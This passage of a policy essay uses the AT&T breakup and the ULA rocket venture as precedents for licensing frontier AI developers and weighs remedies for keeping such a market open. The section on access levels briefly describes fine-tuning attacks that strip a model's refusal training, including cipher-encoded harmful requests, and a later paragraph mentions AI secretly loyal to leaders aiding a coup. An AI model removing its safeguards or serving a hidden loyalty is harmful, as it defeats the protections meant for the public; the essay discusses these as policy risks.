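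AT&T settled in January 1982, partly because it thought it might lose. Four months earlier, Judge Greene had refused to dismiss the case, writing that the government's evidence showed violations over many years. AT&T wanted above all to keep Western Electric and Bell Laboratories. It also wanted to escape the 1956 settlement, which barred it from selling computers. To get both, it gave up its local telephone companies, which became independent on 1 January 1984.

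Greene thought this would work better than a list of rules for AT&T's conduct. Two former officials who had been in charge of regulating AT&T testified that their agency had never been able to regulate it effectively. There was also evidence that whenever a regulator or court stopped one anticompetitive practice, AT&T moved to another. A court that tried to police the whole company would have needed a vast staff.

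The settlement separated local from long-distance service, which the Defense Department had warned against. But it required the local companies to provide a single point of contact for national security and emergencies, and it kept the laboratory and the factory together. Officials had more coordinating to do after the break-up, so they opened a joint centre with the telephone companies in 1984. The network continued to serve the military. For ordinary customers, long-distance calls became much cheaper but local charges rose.

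### Two rocket suppliers become one

In May 2005 Boeing and Lockheed Martin announced that they would combine their rocket businesses in a joint venture, United Launch Alliance (ULA). The two companies were the only suppliers of medium-to-heavy launches to the US government, which had to buy from American companies.

The FTC's staff thought the venture would create a lasting monopoly. In a letter to the Defense Department, Moiseyev (2006), an official in the agency's competition bureau, explained why new companies were unlikely to end it soon. Developing a new rocket took many years and more than $1 billion. Government satellites cost about $1 billion each and took about five years to build, so officials bought launches only from companies with a record of success. Moiseyev wrote that SpaceX might try to enter the market but would need a long time to affect competition.

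Competition between Boeing and Lockheed was already limited, because the Air Force planned to divide its launches between them and pay them a combined subsidy of nearly $550 million a year for infrastructure. The companies claimed that the venture could save about $150 million of that. Moiseyev doubted that a monopoly would pass much of the saving on. He also pointed out that the two companies could still win launches from each other by being more reliable, and that the planned division would end in 2011.

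The Department of Defense (2006) agreed with much of this. It accepted that, on the most negative view, the venture would almost certainly raise prices in the long run, and that the savings did not justify the loss of competition. It supported the venture anyway, because it expected fewer failed launches.

National policy required the department to keep two families of rockets, so that one could fly if the other was grounded. Recovering from a failure took seven months on average. But launches were too few to give two separate teams enough practice, and records from 1973 to 2003 suggested that rockets failed less often when they flew more often. A single team could launch both families and share solutions between them more quickly. When Boeing's rocket had a battery problem, Lockheed's batteries solved it, but the companies spent more than two months sorting out the contract.

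This was a better argument than the one AT&T had drafted for Wilson, because the department gave specific reasons and acknowledged the drawbacks. But the department did not estimate how many failures the venture would prevent, and a standing agreement to share parts might have avoided the battery delay. The department does not support every merger of its suppliers. In 2001 it opposed General Dynamics' proposed purchase of Newport News because the deal would have left one builder of nuclear-powered ships with no comparable benefit to security.

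### The FTC's conditions

In October 2006 the FTC voted five to zero to settle. Its complaint alleged that the venture would break merger law, but the settlement did not try to restore competition between Boeing and Lockheed. It dealt only with harms that the Defense Department considered unnecessary for the security benefits. The Federal Trade Commission's *Decision and Order* (2007) imposed three main conditions for ten years:

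- *Equal treatment.* ULA had to serve all makers of government satellites on equal terms, including competitors of Boeing and Lockheed. Those two companies had to consider other suppliers' rockets fairly when they chose a launch themselves.
- *Information barriers.* ULA could not pass a satellite maker's secrets to its parent companies, apart from narrow exceptions such as technical support. It had to have separate offices, computer networks and staff badges.
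- *A compliance officer.* The defense secretary appointed a government employee who could inspect documents, interview staff and reject contracts. If the officer and a company disagreed, the secretary of the Air Force decided.

The Defense Department was therefore supervising a monopoly it had asked for. As the main customer, it had good reason to do so carefully, but an excluded rocket company might have preferred a more neutral supervisor.

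The commissioners justified the decision in different ways. Kovacic (2007), in *Statement of Commissioner William E. Kovacic*, wrote for himself and two colleagues that the government should normally keep at least two suppliers of every weapon system. He thought the FTC could test a security claim like any other, by asking how a merger would affect price, quality (including the reliability of launches) and innovation. The Federal Trade Commission (2007) was more deferential in its reply to SpaceX, explaining that it had accepted a settlement because the department had advised it that the security benefits outweighed the harm.

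SpaceX's *Comments of Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2006) had asked the FTC to block the venture. SpaceX cited the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the engineers, who had also argued that competition was dangerous. If the FTC allowed the venture, SpaceX wanted ULA to give up its subsidies, or at least not use them to lower prices for other customers, and the Air Force to stop reserving launches years ahead. The FTC answered that it had neither the expertise nor the legal authority to tell the Air Force how to buy launches.

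### SpaceX's entry and the price of a launch

SpaceX had already sued Boeing and Lockheed under antitrust law in 2005. A court dismissed the case the next year because SpaceX did not yet have a rocket that could do the work, so it had not lost any business. An AI developer without a licence could face the same difficulty, since it would have to show that it was ready to compete.

SpaceX got its start from a different customer, NASA. In 2006 NASA agreed to contribute $278 million towards a rocket and capsule that could carry cargo to the International Space Station, and in 2008 it ordered 12 cargo flights for $1.6 billion. These flights helped give SpaceX the launch record that military buyers wanted.

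The Air Force published rules for approving new suppliers in 2011, and SpaceX began the process in 2013. While SpaceX was waiting for approval, the Air Force bought 36 rocket cores from ULA without competition. SpaceX sued the Air Force in 2014 under government purchasing law, not antitrust law, and settled in January 2015 when the Air Force promised to open more launches to competition. An independent review that March criticised officials for trying to make a commercial company follow the usual government approach. The Air Force certified SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket in May 2015, after spending more than $60 million on the process.

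After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Congress restricted military launches that used Russian engines, including the one in ULA's Atlas rocket. This gave the Air Force another reason to want a second supplier.

It is hard to say how much the joint venture raised prices, because costs were already far over budget before it began. *Questioning Defense Merger Mania*, a criticism of the deal by the watchdog POGO, cites a 2004 report by government auditors that put the rocket programme $13.3 billion above its baseline of $18.8 billion. In 2014 Musk told a Senate committee that the Air Force was paying an average of $380 million a launch, while ULA's chief executive put its average at $225 million. They disagreed partly about whether to count the separate infrastructure payments.

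Prices clearly fell once SpaceX could bid. In 2016 it won its first competitive military contract, to launch a navigation satellite for $82.7 million, about 40 per cent less than the Air Force had expected to pay. By the end of that year ULA was advertising its basic Atlas launch for $109 million. Heavier satellites need more expensive rockets, so these figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier averages, but satellite weight alone cannot explain such a large difference.

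The FTC's order probably contributed little to SpaceX's entry. It required rockets to be chosen fairly only when Boeing or Lockheed made the choice, and the government usually bought the launch itself. The order expired on 1 May 2017, the day SpaceX launched its first satellite for the US spy satellite agency. Most of the credit belongs to SpaceX's engineering and to its government customers, who paid for early flights and then certified the rocket. Kovacic had predicted that the Defense Department could create alternatives to ULA through its purchases, though the department took eight years to approve one.

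By April 2025 SpaceX was a larger supplier than ULA. The military planned to give SpaceX 28 of the next 54 major launches, ULA 19, and Blue Origin 7.

### Why the cases ended differently

| Case | Position inside the government | Remedy and security work | Room for new competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T, 1956 | Defense objected, and the attorney general wanted to settle | A sale would have split off a weapons contractor | Little in telephones, more elsewhere |
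| AT&T, 1982 | Defense and Commerce objected, but Justice went on | The laboratory and factory stayed together | Yes, in long distance and equipment |
| ULA, 2006 | Defense objected, and the FTC gave way | Blocking the deal would have left two teams with few launches each | Yes, after certification by the customer |

The Defense Department objected every time, so its opposition alone does not explain why the results differed. In 1981 Baxter, the official in charge of the case, was willing to resist other departments, and a judge examined the department's evidence. Neither condition held in 1956, when the court approved the settlement after a brief hearing. The ULA settlement never went before a judge, because the FTC can settle a merger case by itself. Now that the president can dismiss FTC commissioners who disagree with him, an official at either agency who wanted to resist other departments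 as Baxter did would need the president's support, or at least his indifference.

The choice of remedy also mattered. AT&T could accept the loss of its local companies in 1982 partly because it kept the businesses it valued most, and much of its research and manufacturing for the military stayed intact. An authority dealing with a licensed AI developer could look for a remedy that similarly preserves the work the military needs. If the armed forces relied on developer A's model, they would have a strong objection to splitting up the team that trained it, but a much weaker one to selling A's legal software business or its stake in developer B.

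ULA's monopoly over these launches ended because its customer, the military, wanted another supplier and had the power to approve one. The military could help create another AI supplier by paying developer D to build a model and promising to buy it. But D would still need a licence, and if a different agency issued licences, the military could not give D one, however dissatisfied it was with A.

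## Proposals for keeping a licensed AI market open

No customer could approve a new frontier developer as the military approved SpaceX, so a law that licensed developers would need its own substitute for free entry. Scholars have proposed several, mostly borrowed from the regulation of railways, telephones and electricity. The main AI bills before the US Congress in 2026 make little use of them.

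### What the bills in Congress provide

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) dates the bill's introduction to 23 July and lists it as pending in committee. A large developer would have to file a yearly statement with the Commerce Department and pay a fee, but the bill would not create a licence for developers or give the department power to turn a filing down. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days.

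The duties grow with the developer's size:

| Developer | Who counts | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has begun training a model that uses more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration |
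| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Continuous assessment by a licensed outside body |

A developer must pass both the spending and earnings tests to move up a row, so a start-up that had spent $2 billion but earned only $30 million would need no audit or registration. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Obernolte said the bill covered "only the handful of companies" with the most powerful models. The department could raise the thresholds but not lower them. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill is meant to displace similar state laws in California, New York and Illinois, which would spare a small developer from following several sets of rules. However, the maximum fine for breaking the reporting rules is $1 million a day for every developer, which would hurt the start-up far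 more than Google.

The bill has no competition rule for developers, though it requires a yearly study of barriers to entry among the outside bodies that would assess developers. It also has no provision on whether antitrust law still applies to the companies it regulates, so after *Credit Suisse* judges would have to decide. A developer would probably not get immunity for its prices, which the bill does not regulate, but one sentence preserving antitrust law, like those in the nuclear and telecoms acts, would settle the question.

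One clause could still help competition authorities by requiring a privately held developer to name every owner of 5 per cent or more, which would reveal many of the cloud providers' stakes. After going public, the developer would have to name only owners of 50 per cent or more, although securities law would still reveal some smaller holdings.

The American AI Security Act would come closer to a licence. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, introduced it on 18 September with Mike Lawler, a Republican. Gottheimer had complained that Trump's voluntary order "lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026)). Developers would have to let the NSA evaluate the most powerful models before release, according to Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*. The act would resemble a licence more closely if the NSA could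 then stop a release. Mills mentions no competition provision and no special terms for small developers, though most of them would fall outside a rule limited to the most powerful models.

Other proposals also focus on safety. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators want the federal government to have the power to block unsafe models. A bill published by the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board and provide for testing before release. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes safety frameworks, incident reports and emergency powers but does not mention competition.

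This year's proposals that mention antitrust law tend to relax it. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would let companies coordinate to delay or limit AI for security reasons if they first notify the attorney general. An earlier draft bill would have renewed a law that lets companies exchange warnings about cyber threats without antitrust liability, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

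### Rules for awarding licences

If a legislature did limit the number of developers, it could choose among six main remedies:

| Proposal | Harm it targets | Likely enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Competition test for licences | Officials license too few companies, or companies with the same owner | Licensing authority, advised by the competition authority |
| Time-limited or tendered licences | Incumbents keep their places however badly they perform | Licensing authority |
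| Duty to supply | A developer cuts off or overcharges competitors that build on its model | Competition authority or a specialist regulator |
| Separating cloud from models | A cloud provider favours its own models or learns rivals' secrets | Legislature or court |
| Price and service regulation | All customers pay too much or get poor service | Utility-style regulator |
| Public developer | Customers depend on a few private sellers | Government, as owner |

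A *competition test* would follow the example of the American nuclear reviews. Before granting or renewing a licence, officials would ask the competition authority whether the award would leave the market more concentrated than security required. If they refused a qualified fourth developer, they would have to explain why. They could also forbid anyone to own a large stake in two licence holders, which would apply to the cloud provider that bought into developer B years before the licence existed.

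The obvious objection is delay, since the dispute over the Farley plant outlasted the plant's construction. A deadline of, say, 90 days would help, with a provisional licence in the meantime and a new test at each renewal. A harder objection to answer is that competition officials cannot judge a claim that a fourth developer would be dangerous. They would need independent experts with security clearance, or they would accept whatever the security agencies told them.

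*Tendered licences* are based on the economist Harold Demsetz's 1968 suggestion that companies could compete for the right to be a utility. The company that promised customers the lowest price would win, and would have to bid again when its term ended. An AI authority could tender three five-year licences and judge the bids on price, safety and access for competitors.

Such a tender works only if enough companies bid. When Britain auctioned its regional television licences in 1991, Yorkshire Television bid £37.7 million a year, while Central, which had no challenger, kept a larger region for £2,000. AI licences could easily attract too few bidders, because a company without a licence could not lawfully have trained a frontier model and would struggle to prove that it was able to. The authority could reduce this problem by letting challengers train such a model under supervision without selling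 it.

Short licences also discourage investment. Suppose a developer spends $20 billion on computers that will earn $5 billion a year for five years. With a secure licence, it receives $25 billion. If the licence lasts three years and has an even chance of renewal, the developer's expected revenue is only $20 billion, which leaves no expected profit. It would spend less unless it could sell the computers to whoever replaced it. Longer licences avoid this problem, but they also protect a poor performer for longer, and even five years is a long time in AI.

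### Access duties and separation

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue that AI is already concentrated at several layers, from chips and cloud computing to the models themselves, and that the technology is partly the cause. They would add to ordinary antitrust the older law of networks and utilities, which includes duties to serve customers equally, rules that keep a network's owner out of neighbouring businesses, and public alternatives. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in their paper on market concentration, also worry most about a leading developer extending its power into the products built on its model.

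A *duty to supply* would require each licensed developer to sell access to its model on fair and equal terms, including to companies that compete with its own products. Equal terms alone can fail to protect those competitors. Suppose a developer charges every maker of legal software $120 a year per user, including its own legal division, and sells its own software for $100. The division's loss is only the developer's money moving between departments, but a competitor that matches the price loses $20 on every user. The regulator would therefore have to check the gap between the two prices, as European authorities did with Deutsche Telekom.

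*Separation* deals with A's motive, because A would have no reason to favour a legal software business if it could not own one. For the top of the industry, Narechania and Sitaraman's approach suggests a version that would stop a company from both renting out computing power and developing models. That would remove most of the conflicts the FTC found in the cloud partnerships, without requiring a regulator to inspect thousands of individual decisions.

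The rule would have to cover shareholdings as well as outright ownership. In 1906 Congress forbade railways to carry most goods they had produced themselves, mainly to protect independent coal mines. Three years later the Supreme Court decided that a railway could still carry the coal of a company whose shares it held, and the railways went on owning coal companies. Amazon and Google hold their interests in Anthropic as investments, so a rule with a similar gap would not cover them.

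Forced separation might also make Google's chips and models worse, because the company designs them together. It could also cut off investment from cloud providers, which supplied much of the money that OpenAI and Anthropic used to reach the frontier. A legislature could reply that established developers can now raise money elsewhere, and could let cloud providers keep investing in developers that have no licence yet, provided they sell their shares once the developer receives one. That would preserve early funding, although investors would pay less for shares that they might have to sell quickly.

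### Regulated prices and a public developer

Vipra and Korinek expect the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, in which one company can serve the whole market more cheaply than several can. Suppose it costs $10 billion to train a model and $50 to serve each customer. One developer with 100 million customers has an average cost of $150 per customer. If three developers each train such a model and split the customers equally, the average is $350. This tendency had not produced a monopoly by 2026, when at least five developers were competing at the frontier.

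Natural monopoly is the usual argument for *price and service regulation*. In the traditional American method, a regulator lets a company recover its yearly costs plus a fair return on its capital. A developer with costs of $16 billion, capital of $40 billion and an allowed return of 10 per cent could collect $20 billion from its customers. The regulator could also require the developer to keep its service running and to give notice before withdrawing a model that businesses relied on.

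Regulating prices based on a company's costs works better for electricity, which does not change from year to year. An AI regulator would have to decide whether customers should pay for a failed $3 billion training run. Charging them would give the developer little reason to avoid waste, but making the developer absorb the loss might discourage risky experiments. Britain used a simpler method for British Telecom after 1984, limiting its average price rises to three percentage points below inflation. But the price of a given level of AI ability has fallen so quickly that a cap set in January might be meaningless by June. Vipra and Korinek put more emphasis on minimum standards for quality and safety, which seem easier to set than prices.

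A *public developer*, owned or funded by the government, would sell access at cost. Private developers that charged much more would lose customers, so no regulator would have to set their prices. Sitaraman and Narechania (2023) point out in *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that concentration can threaten national security and resilience, which gives a government a further reason to want another supplier.

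Existing public models are not at the frontier. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion units of text. By the usual rule of thumb, training it took about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations, a sixteenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Catching up would cost billions and require engineers whom private companies pay far more than governments do. A public model a year or two behind could still limit what private developers charge for ordinary work such as translation, though not for work that needs the best model. The government would also be licensing its own competitors, so the agency that awards licences would have to be separate from the one that runs the public model.

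### Three levels of access

Licensed developers would object to most of these access rules on security grounds. How strong the objection is depends on what the competitor receives.

| Level | What the competitor can do | Risk it adds | Who benefits most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | Send requests and receive answers | Misuse that gets past filters, and copying from answers | Makers of software products |
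| Fine-tuning | Have the developer adjust the model with the competitor's data | Loss of safeguards, possibly unnoticed | Makers of specialised models |
| Weights | Run and change its own copy | Theft, and misuse that nobody can stop | Rival developers and cloud providers |

With *use through an interface*, the developer can filter requests, keep records and close an account. If A already sells the model to thousands of businesses, one more customer adds little danger, so A would need evidence that this customer was unusually risky to refuse it. The security argument for refusal is stronger for a restricted model such as Anthropic's Mythos 5. For such a model, A could be required to apply the same vetting to everyone, so that it could not reject a security firm whose safeguards were as good as its own security division's.

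Developers already copy from other models' answers on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. An access duty could let A forbid such copying and check for it. But A might then treat any heavy use by a competitor as copying, so someone other than A should settle such disputes.

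*Fine-tuning* usually still happens on the developer's computers, but it can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, removed much of its protection. Checking the customer's data does not fully solve this. In 2024 Danny Halawi and colleagues taught GPT-4 to read and answer harmful requests written in a cipher, using training examples that each looked innocent. This level of access is therefore riskier than an interface, but it is reversible because the developer can still test the adjusted model and withdraw it. A regulator could reasonably limit it to vetted companies, such as a hospital supplier that needs a model trained on medical records.

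*Possession of the weights* is different because the developer cannot take them back. Anyone with a copy can remove the model's safeguards and run it unmonitored. A copy is also easy to move because, at one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model fit on a portable drive. Every additional holder gives thieves another target. If each holder had a 2 per cent chance of losing the weights in a year, the chance of at least one loss would be about 6 per cent with three holders and about 23 per cent with 13.

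Only the weights would let a competitor run the model independently of A or develop it into something substantially different. An interface helps Northgate sell security software, but it doesn't add another frontier developer to the market. Access to the weights would therefore do the most for competition between developers, but it is also the level of access that security officials have most reason to refuse. A partial solution is to place the weights with a few approved cloud providers, as Anthropic already does when it sells Claude through Amazon and Google. Customers could then choose who ran the model, though A would still decide how to improve it.

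The FRONTIER Act reflects some of these differences. Its examples of changes that may require a new assessment of catastrophic risk include a new fine-tuning service and the release of weights. An emergency order under the bill could also restrict use by particular people or categories of people. A government could therefore exclude a dangerous customer itself, giving written reasons once the order became final. A would then have less excuse for making that decision about its competitors.

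### The argument for no licence

All six remedies are meant to reproduce something that open entry provides without a regulator. Opponents of licensing conclude that the state should not create the scarcity at all. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, argued in 2023 that licensing would concentrate power in a few companies and governments, and that society would be safer if many people could study and use the models. *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI* (von Thun and Hanley, 2024) calls for competition policy to keep AI "open for all", which would be difficult under a cap.

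The best evidence for keeping the market open is that good competitors come from unexpected places. Sitaraman recalls in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* how DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, caught the American leaders "flat footed" with a model that matched or beat theirs using a fraction of the resources. Officials choosing three licence holders a year earlier would have been very unlikely to pick a similar American company.

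But open entry also admits careless developers, and customers cannot protect people who don't use their models. A company whose model helps somebody make a biological weapon may go bankrupt, but that would not undo the harm. If the company had published the weights, closing it would not remove the model. The case against a licence is therefore strongest where officials can still stop a danger after release, as they can when users reach the model only through the developer's interface.

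A state could also license every company that meets its safety standards, without capping the number of licenses. That would address the objection to an arbitrary cap, though high compliance costs could still keep the number of licensed companies small. The FRONTIER Act's registration and emergency orders are a milder alternative, under which a newcomer can start work without first getting official approval.

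### One project or several

Some people who worry about AI risk oppose open entry. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed an international consortium that would be the only body allowed to develop the most advanced AI, with a moratorium on such development by everyone else. A single project would have no domestic competitor to race against, and could delay a model for a year without losing customers. Inspectors would have only one organisation to monitor, and only one set of weights would need protecting. A single project would also avoid the duplicated work of several developers training similar models.

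Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, tentatively opposed merging Western AGI projects into one in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). The paper found the effect on racing unclear, because a merger might slow the race within the West but alarm China into going faster. The effect on security was also unclear, because a single project might be better protected but would be a more attractive target. The paper's main objection was that whoever controlled the project would have far more power than anyone else, with no comparable developer to act as a check.

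In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Forethought warned that a few leaders with exclusive access to the best AI systems could use them to plan a seizure of power, and that AI secretly loyal to those leaders could do work that once required thousands of willing soldiers and officials. Forethought recommended giving several institutions access to advanced capabilities so that they could check each other. An access duty could serve that purpose as well as helping competitors, at least if courts and legislatures were among those entitled to use the models.

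Advocates of a single project can answer that close supervision is the point of their proposal, and that three weakly supervised private companies are no safer. The risk of misuse depends heavily on who the supervisors are. A project answerable to several countries and an elected legislature would be harder to misuse than one answerable only to a president. But three licensed developers would also be a weak check on a president who could withdraw any of their licences at will.

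Having several developers lets supervisors compare them. If one reports that a safeguard is impossible or that a model cannot be cheaper, officials can check the claim against the others. With only one project, they would have to rely on its engineers, as the Defense Department relied on AT&T's. Two or three developers are enough for this comparison, so it is a reason to have more than one but not to admit a tenth.
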